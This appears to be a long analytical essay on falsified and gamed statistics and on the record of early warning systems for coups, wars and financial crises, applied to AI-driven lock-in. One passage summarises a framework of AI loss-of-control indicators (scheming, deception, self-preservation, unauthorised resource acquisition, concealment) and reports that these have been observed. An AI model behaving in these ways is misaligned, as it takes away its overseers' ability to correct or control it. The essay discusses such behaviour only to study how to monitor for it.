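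False figures and gamed figures need different checks. Weighing the nails again would expose a false weight, but it wouldn't reveal gaming, because a gamed weight is accurate. To detect gaming, an inspector has to measure something else, such as whether builders can get the nails they need.

### Dictators' growth figures and night lights

The best-known estimate of how much governments falsify their figures is in Luis Martinez's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022). Martinez compared the gross domestic product (GDP) that 184 countries reported between 1992 and 2013 with satellite measurements of their lights at night. Lights get brighter as economic activity increases, and governments can hardly fake the satellite data.

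The method assumes that true GDP growth equals β times the growth in lights, and that a government reports 1 + θ times the true figure. If democracies report honestly, comparing their reported GDP growth with their growth in lights gives β. The same comparison for autocracies gives β(1 + θ), and dividing that by β gives 1 + θ. If β were 0.3, a 10% increase in lights would correspond to 3% GDP growth in a democracy. An autocracy reporting 4.05% for the same increase would be overstating its growth by 35%.

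Martinez's estimate is also about 35%, so true growth of 2% becomes 2.7% in the official figures. A government that did this every year from 1992 to 2013 would report total growth of 75% when the economy had really grown by 52%.

Martinez tested many explanations in which light and output are related differently in autocracies, perhaps because their industries differ, and none accounted for the difference. An earlier version of the study found a larger excess in years of low growth and before elections, when governments have more reason to exaggerate. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez said that autocracies avoid inflating trade figures, which other countries can check, and inflate public investment and government consumption instead. Different industries would not easily explain this pattern.

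The assumption that democracies are honest is more doubtful. Ho Fai Chan and colleagues used night lights to study democracies and found signs that they overstate growth too. A 1% overstatement preceded a 0.5% rise in support for the government. If democracies overstated growth by 10%, autocracies would be overstating it by about 49% (1.1 × 1.35 = 1.485).

The light data have faults as well. Gibson, Olivia and Boe-Gibson point out that most of the satellites were not designed for economists, and that comparisons over time and in rural areas are especially risky. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) finds that local output rises roughly in proportion to light in Italy and the United States, and nearly so in Brazil, but warns against assuming this elsewhere. Martinez's result is therefore good evidence about autocracies as a group, but only weakly supports conclusions about a single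 country in a given year.

### Argentina's inflation, 2007 to 2016

Argentina's inflation passed 12% in 2006, and subsidies and price controls failed to contain it. In January 2007 the government took control of the national statistics institute, INDEC, and fired the people responsible for the consumer price index. *Argentina's INDEC Under Fire Again* (LatinFinance) reports that the official rate for 2007 was 8.5%, while Goldman Sachs inferred 16% to 20% from tax receipts and supermarket sales.

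The economist Alberto Cavallo measured the gap from abroad. For *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), his software recorded supermarket prices from websites in Argentina and four other Latin American countries every day from October 2007 to March 2011. The other four served as a check on the method. Online inflation averaged 3.0% a year in Chile, against an official 3.2%, and 27.4% in Venezuela, against an official 29.4%. In Argentina it averaged 20.1%, while the official figure was 8.4%. Prices from a second Argentine supermarket gave similar results, as did a basket of 45 foods matched to INDEC's own.

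The monthly correlation between online and official inflation was higher in Argentina than in any of the other four countries, even though Argentina's official figures were false. Cavallo could closely reproduce the official index by taking a third of online inflation. Anyone who checked only the correlation would have rated Argentina's figures the most reliable of the five.

The error also affected other statistics. When corrected using online prices, Argentina's poverty rate in early 2011 rises from 9.9% to 25.9%. In February 2011 the government fined several economists for publishing their own estimates and threatened them with jail. Seven provinces, which depended on federal money, later announced that they would stop publishing theirs.

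The International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina in February 2013 and threatened further sanctions, according to Bretton Woods Project's *Fund censures Argentina over inflation figures* (2013). Two years later the IMF still found the data inadequate. Public Finance Focus' *Argentina's improved inflation data passes IMF test* reports that Mauricio Macri, who became president in December 2015, had promised during the election to repair INDEC. INDEC suspended the index that month, and the IMF lifted its censure in November 2016 (IMF, 2016), almost ten years after the takeover. Outside pressure had achieved little before voters replaced the government, and a government that could no longer lose an election might never have allowed the repair.

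Even then, nobody could recover the prices INDEC should have recorded, so Cavallo and Bertolotto (2016) had to use online data for the years after 2007 in *Serie completa de inflación de Argentina de 1943 a 2016*.

Argentina now has a milder dispute, over an outdated definition. INDEC prepared a new index based on what people bought in 2017–18, but Javier Milei's government postponed it and kept a basket more than two decades old. Carrillo (2026), in *Cuál fue la inflación real con el índice actualizado*, cites private estimates that May's inflation would have been 2.3% under the new index instead of 2.1%. A consultancy's estimate in El Ancasti's *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado* implies that prices are about 3.6% higher than the official index shows. In the earlier dispute, the comparable gap was close to 50% by March 2011.

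In September a government spokesman accepted that the methods needed updating but ruled out a change because an election year was approaching (Ámbito's *INDEC*). The delay is convenient for the government, but a change just before an election would also look suspicious. Setting update dates years in advance would avoid both problems.

### The American dismissal

On August 1, 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported weak job growth and sharply lowered its figures for the previous two months. President Trump dismissed the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and called the numbers "rigged", without offering evidence. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) found that uncertainty about economic policy then rose sharply. It estimates that public trust in the figures is worth about $25 for every dollar of the agency's budget. The estimate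 is rough because new tariffs announced that week also worried businesses. Erica Groshen is also a former head of the BLS.

Nobody has found evidence of manipulation since the dismissal. Mutikani (2026) notes in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* that the agency has kept reporting unwelcome news, including job losses in some months. On August 7, 2026, it published the largest downward revisions since those before the dismissal. Hours later, the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a BLS economist since 2015, as commissioner.

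The data have become less complete, though. A 43-day government shutdown prevented the household survey for October 2025, so that month has no unemployment rate, a first in the history of the BLS. The BLS also cut its sample of consumer prices and ended about 350 producer price indexes for lack of resources. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. In *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* (Heckman, 2026), experts warn that replacing the lost expertise will take time.

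A statistical agency that collects less data can come under more political pressure. Cutting a sample by a fifth increases its random error by about 12%, and noisier first estimates need larger revisions. The president cited large revisions as proof of rigging.

### Why reversibility is harder to measure honestly

Unlike most statistical errors, errors in indicators of reversibility are related to what is being measured, because the people closing off other people's options often produce the data and gain if nobody notices. As they become more powerful, they can also hide more. This fits Martinez's finding that governments overstate more where they face weaker constraints.

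Suppose the true danger, D, runs from 0 to 100, and a government can hide D percent of it. The reported danger is then

D × (1 − D/100).

| True danger | Reported danger |
|---|---|
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 80 | 16 |
| 95 | 5 |

The reported figure never exceeds 25, so an alarm set at 30 would never go off. Once D passes 50, the reported figure falls as the situation gets worse. A reported figure of 16 could therefore come from a fairly free country or from one close to lock-in, and no correction factor would show which. Argentina's official inflation rate was easier to correct for, because multiplying it by about three gave a good estimate throughout.

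Argentines also saw the real prices whenever they went shopping, but few people see firsthand how many officials could still block a decision or how often staff overrule an AI system.

### Safeguards and how they fail

Satellite data and online prices are hard for a government to control, but they cover only what is visible from outside. Analysts also have to decide how much weight to give them. For countries with poor statistics, *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) recommends weighting official growth and growth predicted from lights about equally. If the official figure is 8% and the lights suggest 4%, the estimate is 6%. This works well for honest mistakes, but a government that expects the averaging and wants people to believe 8% can report 12%.

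Mirror statistics compare two parties' records of the same transaction, such as one country's reported exports to another and the other's reported imports from it. Shipping costs and goods that pass through third countries can make these records differ even when neither is falsified. Martinez's finding on trade suggests that the prospect of such a comparison deters falsification, but also shifts it to figures nobody else records.

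Digit tests check figures for patterns that invented numbers tend to lack. Under Benford's law, the first digit in many large collections of figures is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% of the figures begin with 1 and under 5% with 9. Multiplying every figure by the same number preserves this pattern, so the test would not detect a government that reported a third of every true figure. Some honest data also fail the test, especially when the figures fall in a narrow range.

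Legal independence protects statisticians only as far as the government respects it. McEntarfer had a four-year term and lost the job after about 18 months. A government can also cut the budget without changing the law, or make staff easier to dismiss. In Argentina, Agustín Salvia, who runs a university centre that measures poverty, said in December 2026 that INDEC was not autonomous and resembled a government department (Ámbito's *Agustín Salvia cuestionó la metodología del INDEC*).

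Having several producers of figures helps if the government cannot silence them all. The city of Buenos Aires publishes its own inflation figure, which was well above the national 2.1% in July 2026 (Jueguen, 2026, *La inflación cortó la racha a la baja y fue de 2,1%*). Some difference is normal, because the two figures cover different places. But a second producer can be vulnerable too. The head of Argentina's congressional budget office resigned in August after a committee led by one of the president's allies restricted the office's technical reports (Hak, *Congreso*). The protection therefore depends on how many producers need the government's money or permission. Expert ratings from abroad avoid that dependence, though the experts may have biases of their own.

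A missing series should count as evidence that a government may be hiding something. Suppose that 10% of governments have something to hide, that these fail to publish a given series 40% of the time, and that the others fail 5% of the time. A missing figure then raises the chance that a government is hiding something from 10% to 47%. The reason for the gap should change this estimate. The American government shutdown stopped many programmes at once and had nothing to do with that month's unemployment rate, whereas a government that cancels one survey after a bad result deserves much more suspicion. Analysts should also avoid averages that drop missing cases, since a government can then protect its score by withholding bad figures.

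### When the gap becomes the indicator

Two honest series rarely agree exactly, so the difficulty is telling a bias from ordinary noise. According to Cavallo, Argentina's official index was missing an average of 0.84 percentage points of inflation each month. Suppose that the monthly difference between two honest series varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. After n months the accumulated bias is 0.84n, while the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of only 0.8√n. The ratio is

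0.84n / 0.8√n = 1.05√n.

The test statistic passes 3, a common threshold for ruling out chance, in the ninth month. A bias of 0.2 points a month would take 12 years to reach the same threshold. Recalculating the official series from the same raw data is therefore a better way to detect small distortions, as private economists did with Argentina's postponed basket.

Analysts should treat the gap between official and independent figures as an indicator in its own right once it has grown in one direction for longer than chance would explain, the direction suits the producer, and no published change in method accounts for it. They should then stop averaging the two series and use the independent one to estimate the level. The gap itself now measures how far the government can depart from the truth without a court, a legislature or its own statisticians stopping it. If the gap widens, constraints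 on the government are probably weakening, even if both series show improvement.

The gap between official and independent figures may close because the official figures have become honest or because the independent producer has given in. When the seven Argentine provinces stopped publishing their own figures, their disagreement with INDEC disappeared from the data.

### Figures held by AI companies

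AI companies choose most of what they publish about their internal systems, and they can change the definitions between reports. Suppose a company says in March that AI led 30% of its research, counting only projects that AI planned from start to finish. In June it also counts projects for which AI drafted the first plan, and reports 44%. If the June figure would have been 33% under the old definition, 11 of the 14 extra points come from the new definition. The company could show this with little extra work by publishing the figure under both definitions in the quarter it makes the change.

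Companies also stop disclosing figures. OpenAI published the size and training compute of GPT-3 in 2020 but left both out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Those may have been the real reasons, but outsiders could no longer track either figure from OpenAI's reports.

The direction of any bias in a company's figures is harder to guess than in a government's inflation figures, because the company may want investors to think that its AI does most of its research and regulators to think that progress is under control. Comparing what it tells different audiences is a useful check, and METR did this with Anthropic's public and private risk reports. Stock market filings deserve extra weight because false statements in them can lead to lawsuits.

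Chip makers' sales and cloud providers' revenue can serve as mirror statistics for a developer's compute, and satellite images of cooling equipment can show roughly how much power a data centre could use. None of these sources shows how much of the compute goes to research. Outsiders need access to find that out, and an evaluator whose access the company can end at any time is about as vulnerable as Argentina's provinces were. A contract lasting several years would help, especially if it let the evaluator announce that the company had ended it early.

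Regulators could also remove the incentive to withhold figures. If a rule required extra testing once AI led more than half of a company's research, regulators could treat any company that stopped reporting the share as being above half. Companies below that level would then have a reason to keep reporting. A company above it could still falsely report 30%, so regulators would also need to check a random sample of projects.

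## How well have early warning systems predicted coups, state collapse and financial crises?

An indicator can be well chosen and honestly reported and still fail to predict what happens next. No society has completed an AI transition, so evidence on how well warnings work has to come from fields with longer records. Forecasters of coups, civil wars and financial crises have published predictions for decades, and others have checked those predictions against events.

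### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 2% of 160 countries, about three a year, slide into serious instability. A model catches 80% of these cases and correctly clears 80% of the other countries. Each year it raises 2.6 correct alarms and 31 false ones, so only about one alarm in 13 is right. In general, if b is the base rate (how common the event is), s the share of events the model catches and f the share of quiet cases that set off an alarm, then

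share of alarms that are right = sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

Catching every case would raise the share of correct alarms to only about 9%. Clearing 99% of the stable countries instead of 80% would raise it to 62%. When an event is rare, reducing false alarms therefore raises this share much more than catching the last few cases does.

An alarm that is right one time in 13 can still be useful, since it raises a country's estimated risk from 2% to 7.5%. Acting on every alarm makes sense if a successful response saves more than 13 times what each response costs. Sending diplomats might pass that test, while sending troops probably would not.

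The record can also make a system look less accurate than it is. If a government heeds a warning and prevents the crisis, the warning counts as a false alarm.

### Instability and state collapse

The best-known political model comes from the CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) identified 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003, including civil wars, genocides, the collapse of central governments and sharp turns from democracy to authoritarian rule. An episode began in only 1.9% of about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year).

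The researchers compared 117 countries, two years before trouble began, with 351 stable ones from the same regions and years. Four variables were enough to separate the groups:

- the type of regime, in five categories
- infant mortality
- armed conflict in at least four neighbouring states
- state discrimination against a minority

Regime type was the strongest predictor of instability. The odds of instability were about 37 times higher in partial democracies with bitterly polarised factions than in full autocracies. Adding measures of inequality, ethnic diversity and oil exports did not improve the predictions.

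The model classified just over 80% of both groups correctly, and 75% when it used data from four years before the outcome.

Goldstone and colleagues then ranked every eligible country for each year from 1995 to 2004, using only earlier data to set the weights. The top fifth of the ranking contained 18 of the 21 cases in which instability followed two years later, but also 233 country-years in which it did not. If each country-year in the top fifth counted as an alarm, about one alarm in 14 was right, close to the figure calculated above. Limiting alarms to the top tenth would have caught 14 cases, with about one alarm in nine right. The researchers had chosen the four variables using data that included most of those years, so the test was not completely blind.

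In the original samples, 87% of the countries in the top tenth went on to instability. That figure is so much higher mainly because the researchers built the samples so that a quarter of the countries were heading for instability. To interpret a claim that a model is "87% accurate", readers need to know how common the event was in the test data.

In *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019), Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues found that the model performed best in 1995–2004, the decade it was tested on, and relatively poorly afterwards. One example is the Arab uprisings of 2011, which broke out in autocracies, although the model treats full autocracy as one of the two safest types of regime. But the uprisings did not account for the whole decline, and two other well-known forecasting models had similar problems. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

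The economist Timur Kuran explained in 1991 why revolutions surprise people. Citizens of a repressive state hide their opinions, and many will protest only after seeing others do so. A small difference in people's readiness to protest can therefore decide whether a protest spreads or dies out, as it can when soldiers refuse orders. Observers cannot measure that readiness while people have good reason to hide it.

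### Coups

Predictive Heuristics' *How are coups measured?* reports a test of coup forecasts by the political scientists Andreas Beger and Michael Ward for 2010 to 2019, when coup attempts occurred in 1.2% of country-years. Their model assigned a higher risk to a country-year with an attempt than to one without in 81% of comparisons. But its average precision, roughly the share of alarms that were right, averaged across all possible alarm thresholds, was only 4.7%, compared with 1.2% for random guessing. Reporting only the 81% figure can therefore make a weak warning system look strong.

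Before Thailand's coup in May 2014, Beger and Ward's model gave the country a 9% chance of an irregular change of leader within six months. Beger called this 50 times the base rate in a comment under Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014). However, that base rate, 45 events in about 27,000 observations, appears to be monthly. The six-month rate would be about 1%, so the forecast was about nine times the base rate.

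The forecasts did worse a year later. Rebels forced Yemen's president from the capital in the first half of 2015, but Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015) shows that Yemen was not among the five countries with the highest forecasts. Burkina Faso, which led the list at 5.8%, had a failed coup that September, less than three months after the forecast period ended.

Low-probability forecasts take a long time to check. Good Authority's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?* explains that ten countries with a 10% risk each should produce one coup attempt on average. Even if every forecast is correct, there is a 35% chance that none of them will have one. Human forecasters face the same problem. In 2025, 69 participants in the RAND Forecasting Initiative put the chance of a successful coup in Africa within six months at 28%, and soldiers then took power in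 Madagascar. That single result cannot show whether 28% was too low.

Forecasts can be produced quickly, but keeping a forecasting system running is harder. Ward and Beger (2017), in *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes*, describe issuing forecasts every month during 2015, sometimes only five days into the period they covered. CoupCast, a public coup-forecasting project, published no estimates after August 2021 and was still preparing a relaunch for spring 2025. After the estimates stopped, soldiers seized power in Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon.

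### Wars that continue and wars that begin

Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo developed the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which forecasts deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. According to ReliefWeb, it correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. To judge that record, we would need to know how many a forecaster would have got right by copying the previous year's list. The ten countries with the highest VIEWS forecasts for 2026, led by Ukraine, were all already in conflict.

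*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that in an earlier competition most models did worse on common measures than a forecast of no change. Even sophisticated models failed to predict wars in previously peaceful places. In *The Currents of Conflict* (2025), a model that used only the history of conflict did almost as well as the full VIEWS system. Its average precision was 27%, far higher than for coups, as one would expect if wars mostly continue where they are already being fought.

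New wars and sudden escalations are harder to predict. In early 2020 the VIEWS team saw signs of decreasing risk in Mozambique, according to Hegre et al. (2020). Insurgents there captured the port of Mocímboa da Praia that August. *Promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting* describes the violence in Ethiopia later that year as widely unanticipated. Predicting a loss of reversibility is hard in the same way, because the warning has to come before the first lock-in.

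Hegre and colleagues asked the teams in their new competition to forecast a full range of outcomes instead of one number. A single average can hide the small risks of disaster that early warning systems are meant to detect. For example, a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both average 1.2 deaths, but only the first includes a risk of a massacre.

Researchers also disagree about how far ahead to forecast. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) suggests that 12 months is probably too long for reliable forecasts of how violence will develop. ACLED, a monitoring organisation, goes further in *Early warning and fundamentals* (2025), urging analysts to "stop pretending we accurately predict conflict" and to concentrate on monitoring, diagnosis and short-term warnings. Goldstone and colleagues' two-year results are consistent with this, since they identify fragile countries but give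 little indication of when trouble will start.

### Financial crises

The economists Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart developed the signals approach in the late 1990s, partly with Saul Lizondo. They tracked about 15 monthly indicators, such as exports and the exchange rate, in 20 countries from 1970 to 1995. An indicator sends a signal when it crosses a threshold. The signal is good if a currency crisis follows within 24 months and is otherwise noise. For each indicator, the economists chose the threshold that minimised

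noise-to-signal ratio = (share of quiet months with a signal) / (share of pre-crisis months with a signal).

An indicator with a ratio of 1 is no better than chance. The best indicator was an unusually strong currency after adjusting for inflation. Its ratio was about 0.19, and a crisis followed about two thirds of its signals.

This looks far better than the political models, but much of the difference comes from the long two-year window. The sample had 76 currency crises, so up to 76 × 24 = 1,824 of its 6,240 months, or 29%, fell in the two years before a crisis. Dividing the base-rate odds by the noise-to-signal ratio gives the odds that a signal is right. With a ratio of 0.19, about 68% of signals are right at a base rate of 29%, but only about 10% are right at a base rate of 2%.

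Andrew Berg and Catherine Pattillo later tested how well the approach would have predicted the Asian crisis of 1997 and found its forecasts somewhat informative but unreliable.

The 2008 crisis was a harder test. Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel examined more than 60 possible causes in 107 countries, including property prices, bank regulation and foreign debt, but could not link most of the commonly cited causes to how badly each country suffered. They did not try to predict the timing of the crisis, which a warning system must also do. Jeffrey Frankel and George Saravelos had more success, finding that countries with large currency reserves tended to suffer less.

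*Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), by Robin Greenwood and three colleagues, covers 42 countries since 1950. When credit to businesses or households had grown unusually fast over three years while share or house prices also soared, a financial crisis began within the next three years about 40% of the time. The rate was about 7% when neither credit nor prices had grown unusually fast. Regulators use a related measure, the credit gap, to help decide how much capital banks must hold.

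| Forecast | Usual rate | Rate after an alarm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instability two years later, top fifth (Goldstone and colleagues) | 1.7% | 7% | 4.3 |
| The same, top tenth | 1.7% | 11% | 6.6 |
| Coup attempts (Predictive Heuristics, average precision) | 1.2% | 4.7% | 3.9 |
| Currency crisis within two years (Kaminsky and Reinhart's best indicator) | up to 29% | about 67% | 2.3 |
| Financial crisis within three years (Greenwood and colleagues) | 7% | 40% | 5.7 |

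The measures differ, so the last column allows only a rough comparison. Still, the financial models have no clear advantage after adjusting for how often each kind of event occurs. Their alarms are right more often mainly because financial crises are more common over the periods the models cover.

Credit growth is also a useful indicator because economists understand how it does damage. Heavy borrowing makes banks and households vulnerable to a fall in prices, whatever causes the fall. Such an indicator measures how badly a shock would hurt without predicting the shock. Similarly, a count of the staff who could work without an AI system measures how badly losing the system would hurt, whatever the cause.

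### Slower recovery before a tipping point

Ecologists have proposed a warning sign that doesn't require data from past crises. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, a phenomenon called critical slowing down. Similarly, a ball pushed repeatedly in a gradually flattening bowl takes longer to roll back each time, until eventually it doesn't return.

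In the simplest model, a deviation x from the normal state shrinks at the rate dx/dt = −λx, where λ is the speed of recovery. If random shocks of constant strength σ keep disturbing the system, then

correlation between measurements a time Δ apart = e^(−λΔ), and variance = σ²/(2λ).

If λ falls from 1 to 0.1 per week, the correlation between one week's measurement and the next rises from 0.37 to 0.90, and the variance increases tenfold. An observer could detect both changes without knowing their cause. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested the idea by gradually adding predatory fish to a lake in Michigan. They saw warning signs more than a year before the lake's food web had finished changing.

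Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings objected in 2012 that researchers often test warning signs, such as slow recovery from disturbances, on systems they already know to have collapsed. A fair test must also include systems that never collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point and picked out the few that collapsed by chance. Many of these showed the warning signs, because a system that collapses by chance has to move in the same direction for a while, which looks like slow recovery. They compared the mistake to the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses how often guilty people match the evidence with how often people who match it are guilty.

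There is much less data on politics than on a lake with automatic sensors. With 20 annual figures before a change and 20 after it, a rise in the correlation from 0.4 to 0.7 could easily be chance. There may also be no sign of slowing recovery before a sudden coup, since the shock can overturn a system that was recovering normally the day before.

Observers could instead time recoveries directly, by recording how long hospitals take to resume normal work after each AI outage, or how many months emergency powers remain in force after an emergency ends. Longer recoveries would be concerning even without a tipping point, because they mean reversal already takes longer. They would be especially worrying if the theoretical thresholds for skill loss are real.

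### Indications and warning

Intelligence agencies developed a different method during the Cold War, known as indications and warning. Analysts list the steps an enemy would have to take before attacking, such as calling up reservists and moving fuel, and watch for them. They don't need data on many past invasions, because they know what an army has to do to prepare for one. In early 2022, weeks before Russia invaded, American officials reported that it had moved blood supplies towards Ukraine. An army needs much more blood for a war than for an exercise.

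Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply this method to AI. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer prevent, contain or reverse what an AI system does, which would be a form of lock-in. An indicator, in their terms, is a behaviour that could signal this danger, while an indication is evidence that the behaviour has occurred. They propose seven indicators:

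- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- pursuit of unintended goals that seemed harmless in training
- gradual drift in behaviour

Their warning scale runs from level 0, with no indications, to level 5, where corrective measures no longer work. At level 1, indications appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across several deployments. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

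Two analysts could rate the same incident differently because it is unclear whether level 4 requires all of its conditions or only one. A single incident with three indicators qualifies for level 4 if one condition is enough, but might be only level 2 if all are necessary. The scale also gives no number for "widespread". Before using it, an organisation would need to settle these points and have several analysts independently rate the same set of incidents as a trial.

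Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven indicators had already appeared by February 2026. Further warning therefore has to come from changes in how often they occur and how serious they are. The Institute for Security and Technology, which published the framework, also says there is not yet hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control. An army needs fuel to invade, but nobody knows which of the seven behaviours, if any, must come before a loss of control.

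The method would work better for routes to lock-in whose requirements are known. For example, a president who wanted to rule through automated police would have to buy the equipment, obtain authority to use it and take control of it away from officers who might refuse orders. Analysts could look for evidence of these steps in budgets, decrees and staffing changes.

### When people ignore a correct warning

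The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Warning without response* describes how, over 30 years, early warning systems have developed from centralised forecasting tools into platforms that use AI and real-time data. Better forecasts would not have solved the problem in the following cases.

On January 11, 1994, Roméo Dallaire, who commanded UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, reported that an informant had described hidden weapons and a plan to kill Tutsi. UN headquarters refused permission to seize the weapons. The genocide began in April and killed more than half a million people.

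Food security experts began warning of a crisis in Somalia in 2010, but most of the aid arrived only after the UN declared a famine in July 2011. Researchers later estimated that about 258,000 people had died. When severe drought returned in 2017, donors acted earlier and there was no famine.

In 2005, three years before the global financial crisis, the economist Raghuram Rajan told a conference of central bankers that financial innovation might have made a disastrous collapse more likely. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called his basic premise misguided.

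False alarms can make people less willing to heed later warnings. In spring 1973 Israel partially mobilised its forces because it feared an Egyptian attack that did not come. When Egypt and Syria massed troops that October, Israeli intelligence considered war unlikely until hours before they attacked.

These cases cannot be used to estimate how often warnings are right, because people remember the ignored warnings that came true and forget the ones that did not. Choosing cases this way repeats the error that Boettiger and Hastings identified. Judging how much attention a source of warnings deserves requires a list of everything it warned about.

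### Should indicators be combined?

Combining forecasts often improves accuracy. PRIO reports that a weighted average of the models in the earlier VIEWS competition predicted better than the typical single model. This works because the models' errors differ, so some of them cancel out.

Combining two indicators involves a tradeoff between false alarms and missed cases. Suppose two independent indicators each catch 80% of cases and falsely flag 20% of the rest, with a base rate of 2%. If an alarm requires both, the pair catches 64% of cases and about one alarm in four is right. If either is enough, the pair catches 96%, but only one alarm in 19 is right. The gains shrink if both indicators rely on the same experts or the same company's data, because they then tend to be wrong together.

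An overall score for reversibility raises another difficulty. Suppose withdrawing a harmful AI system requires four things: someone to notice the harm, legal authority to stop the system, money, and trained staff. Each has a score from 0 to 1.

| Way of combining the scores | Country A (1, 1, 1, 0) | Country B (0.75 each) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Product | 0 | 0.32 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.75 |

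Country A has no trained staff and cannot withdraw the system, yet its average is the same as Country B's. The minimum and the product both show the gap, as with the conditions for emigrating. If the scores are independent probabilities and every condition is necessary, the product is the chance of success. The United Nations made a similar change to its Human Development Index in 2010, when it replaced a simple average of health, education and income with a geometric mean, so that a high score on one could no longer fully make up for a low score on another.

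Multiplying the four scores would be wrong if they described alternative routes to success and any one route was enough. Country A would then be certain to succeed. Analysts therefore have to work out how the parts depend on each other before choosing a formula. Using the lowest score also tends to exaggerate problems when measurements are noisy. If all four true scores are 0.75 and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest reading will average about 0.65.

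*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues) proposes a composite index of how much power different groups have over AI and the people it affects. The index would measure the sources of an actor's power, how the actor uses it, which matters it covers and how strong it is. It has no data yet. Kim and colleagues have concentrated on the theoretical framework, the first of ten steps in an OECD handbook on building composite indices, and have not chosen the final indicators or their weights.

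They recommend the Delphi method for those decisions, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The experts would include people from technology companies, whose knowledge would help, but the companies would then have a say in how the index measured their own power. Publishing the results under different weights would show whether their influence mattered.

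Kim and colleagues also repeat a warning against measuring power as a single number, even though they plan to produce an aggregate score. A large disparity in power can still be reversible. A small advantage that nobody could ever take away would be more dangerous than a company's enormous power that a regulator could remove within a month. To measure reversibility, the index would also need to record who could undo each advantage, how quickly, and with what losses.

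### Forecasting without past cases

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 coups, coup attempts and conspiracies since 1945. Nobody can compile such a list of AI-driven lock-ins. If none has occurred in the four years since ChatGPT's release, that rules out only an annual probability above 53% at 95% confidence, so the record so far is compatible with a very wide range of risks. Counting each country separately doesn't solve this, because many countries rely on the same few AI suppliers and so are not independent cases. If they were independent, 160 countries over four years would provide 640 country-years and lower the limit to about 0.5% per country a year.

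Models built on past crises can help identify fragile countries, but AI may change the relationships they rely on. Their data come from coups that needed soldiers and governments that needed taxpayers. If machines replace both, the forecasts could fail when they are most needed, as the Task Force model became less accurate when the causes of instability changed.

Forecasters can still make their claims testable. Hegre and colleagues required teams to submit their predictions before the forecast year began, so nobody could adjust a model afterwards. Observers of AI could do the same for events that would be steps towards lock-in, such as whether a named government will allow automated arrests by the end of 2027, or whether a hospital will fail its next switch-off drill. They should compare the accuracy of their predictions with that of a forecast of no change. A poor record on such questions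 would be a strong reason to doubt that someone can foresee lock-in, though a good record would not prove that they can.

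## Should an indicator trigger a response fixed in advance?

A trigger is an indicator value at which a response agreed in advance is due. Triggers are attractive mainly because they save time. In the earlier example of an annual statistic, measuring, deciding and acting took 44 months, which was too slow for a lead time of 36. If parliament had already chosen the response, it would not have needed 12 months to decide, and the total would have fallen to 32 months with no improvement in the statistics. With quarterly figures as well, the total would have been 16 months, short enough even for a lead time of 18.

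### The case for deciding early

Warnings are usually ambiguous, so someone can nearly always argue for another study, and whoever gains from the present arrangement also gains from the delay. If an agency automates 3% of its work each month, it will automate another 18% during a six-month review, before anyone decides whether it should.

Promises also get harder to keep. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott imagine a government that wants nobody to live on a flood plain and announces that it will not build flood defences there. People build houses anyway, because they expect the government to protect them once there are enough houses. By then the defences are sensible, so the government builds them. It would have been better if nobody had moved there, but only a promise that was hard to break would have kept people away.

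A regulator of AI can get into the same position. Suppose a department would save 10 by dismissing the staff who can work without its AI system, but would lose 30 if the regulator responded by halting further automation. It will dismiss them unless it thinks there is at least a one in three chance that the regulator will act. If a halt becomes more disruptive once the staff have gone, the department has good reason to expect the regulator to relent.

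### The case against

False alarms also trigger automatic responses. Warnings of political instability have been wrong about 13 times out of 14, and a fixed response would have gone ahead every time. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, thinks this matters little for dangerous AI. She argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that stopping too much does far less harm than stopping too little, and that society would be unlikely to forget to start again. That argument depends on the danger being catastrophic, so it wouldn't justify suspending a breast screening system that finds cancers radiologists miss.

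In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that arguments like Grace's can justify almost any amount of precaution. They also advise against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off responses automatically, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when the time comes, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone has changed policy dramatically.

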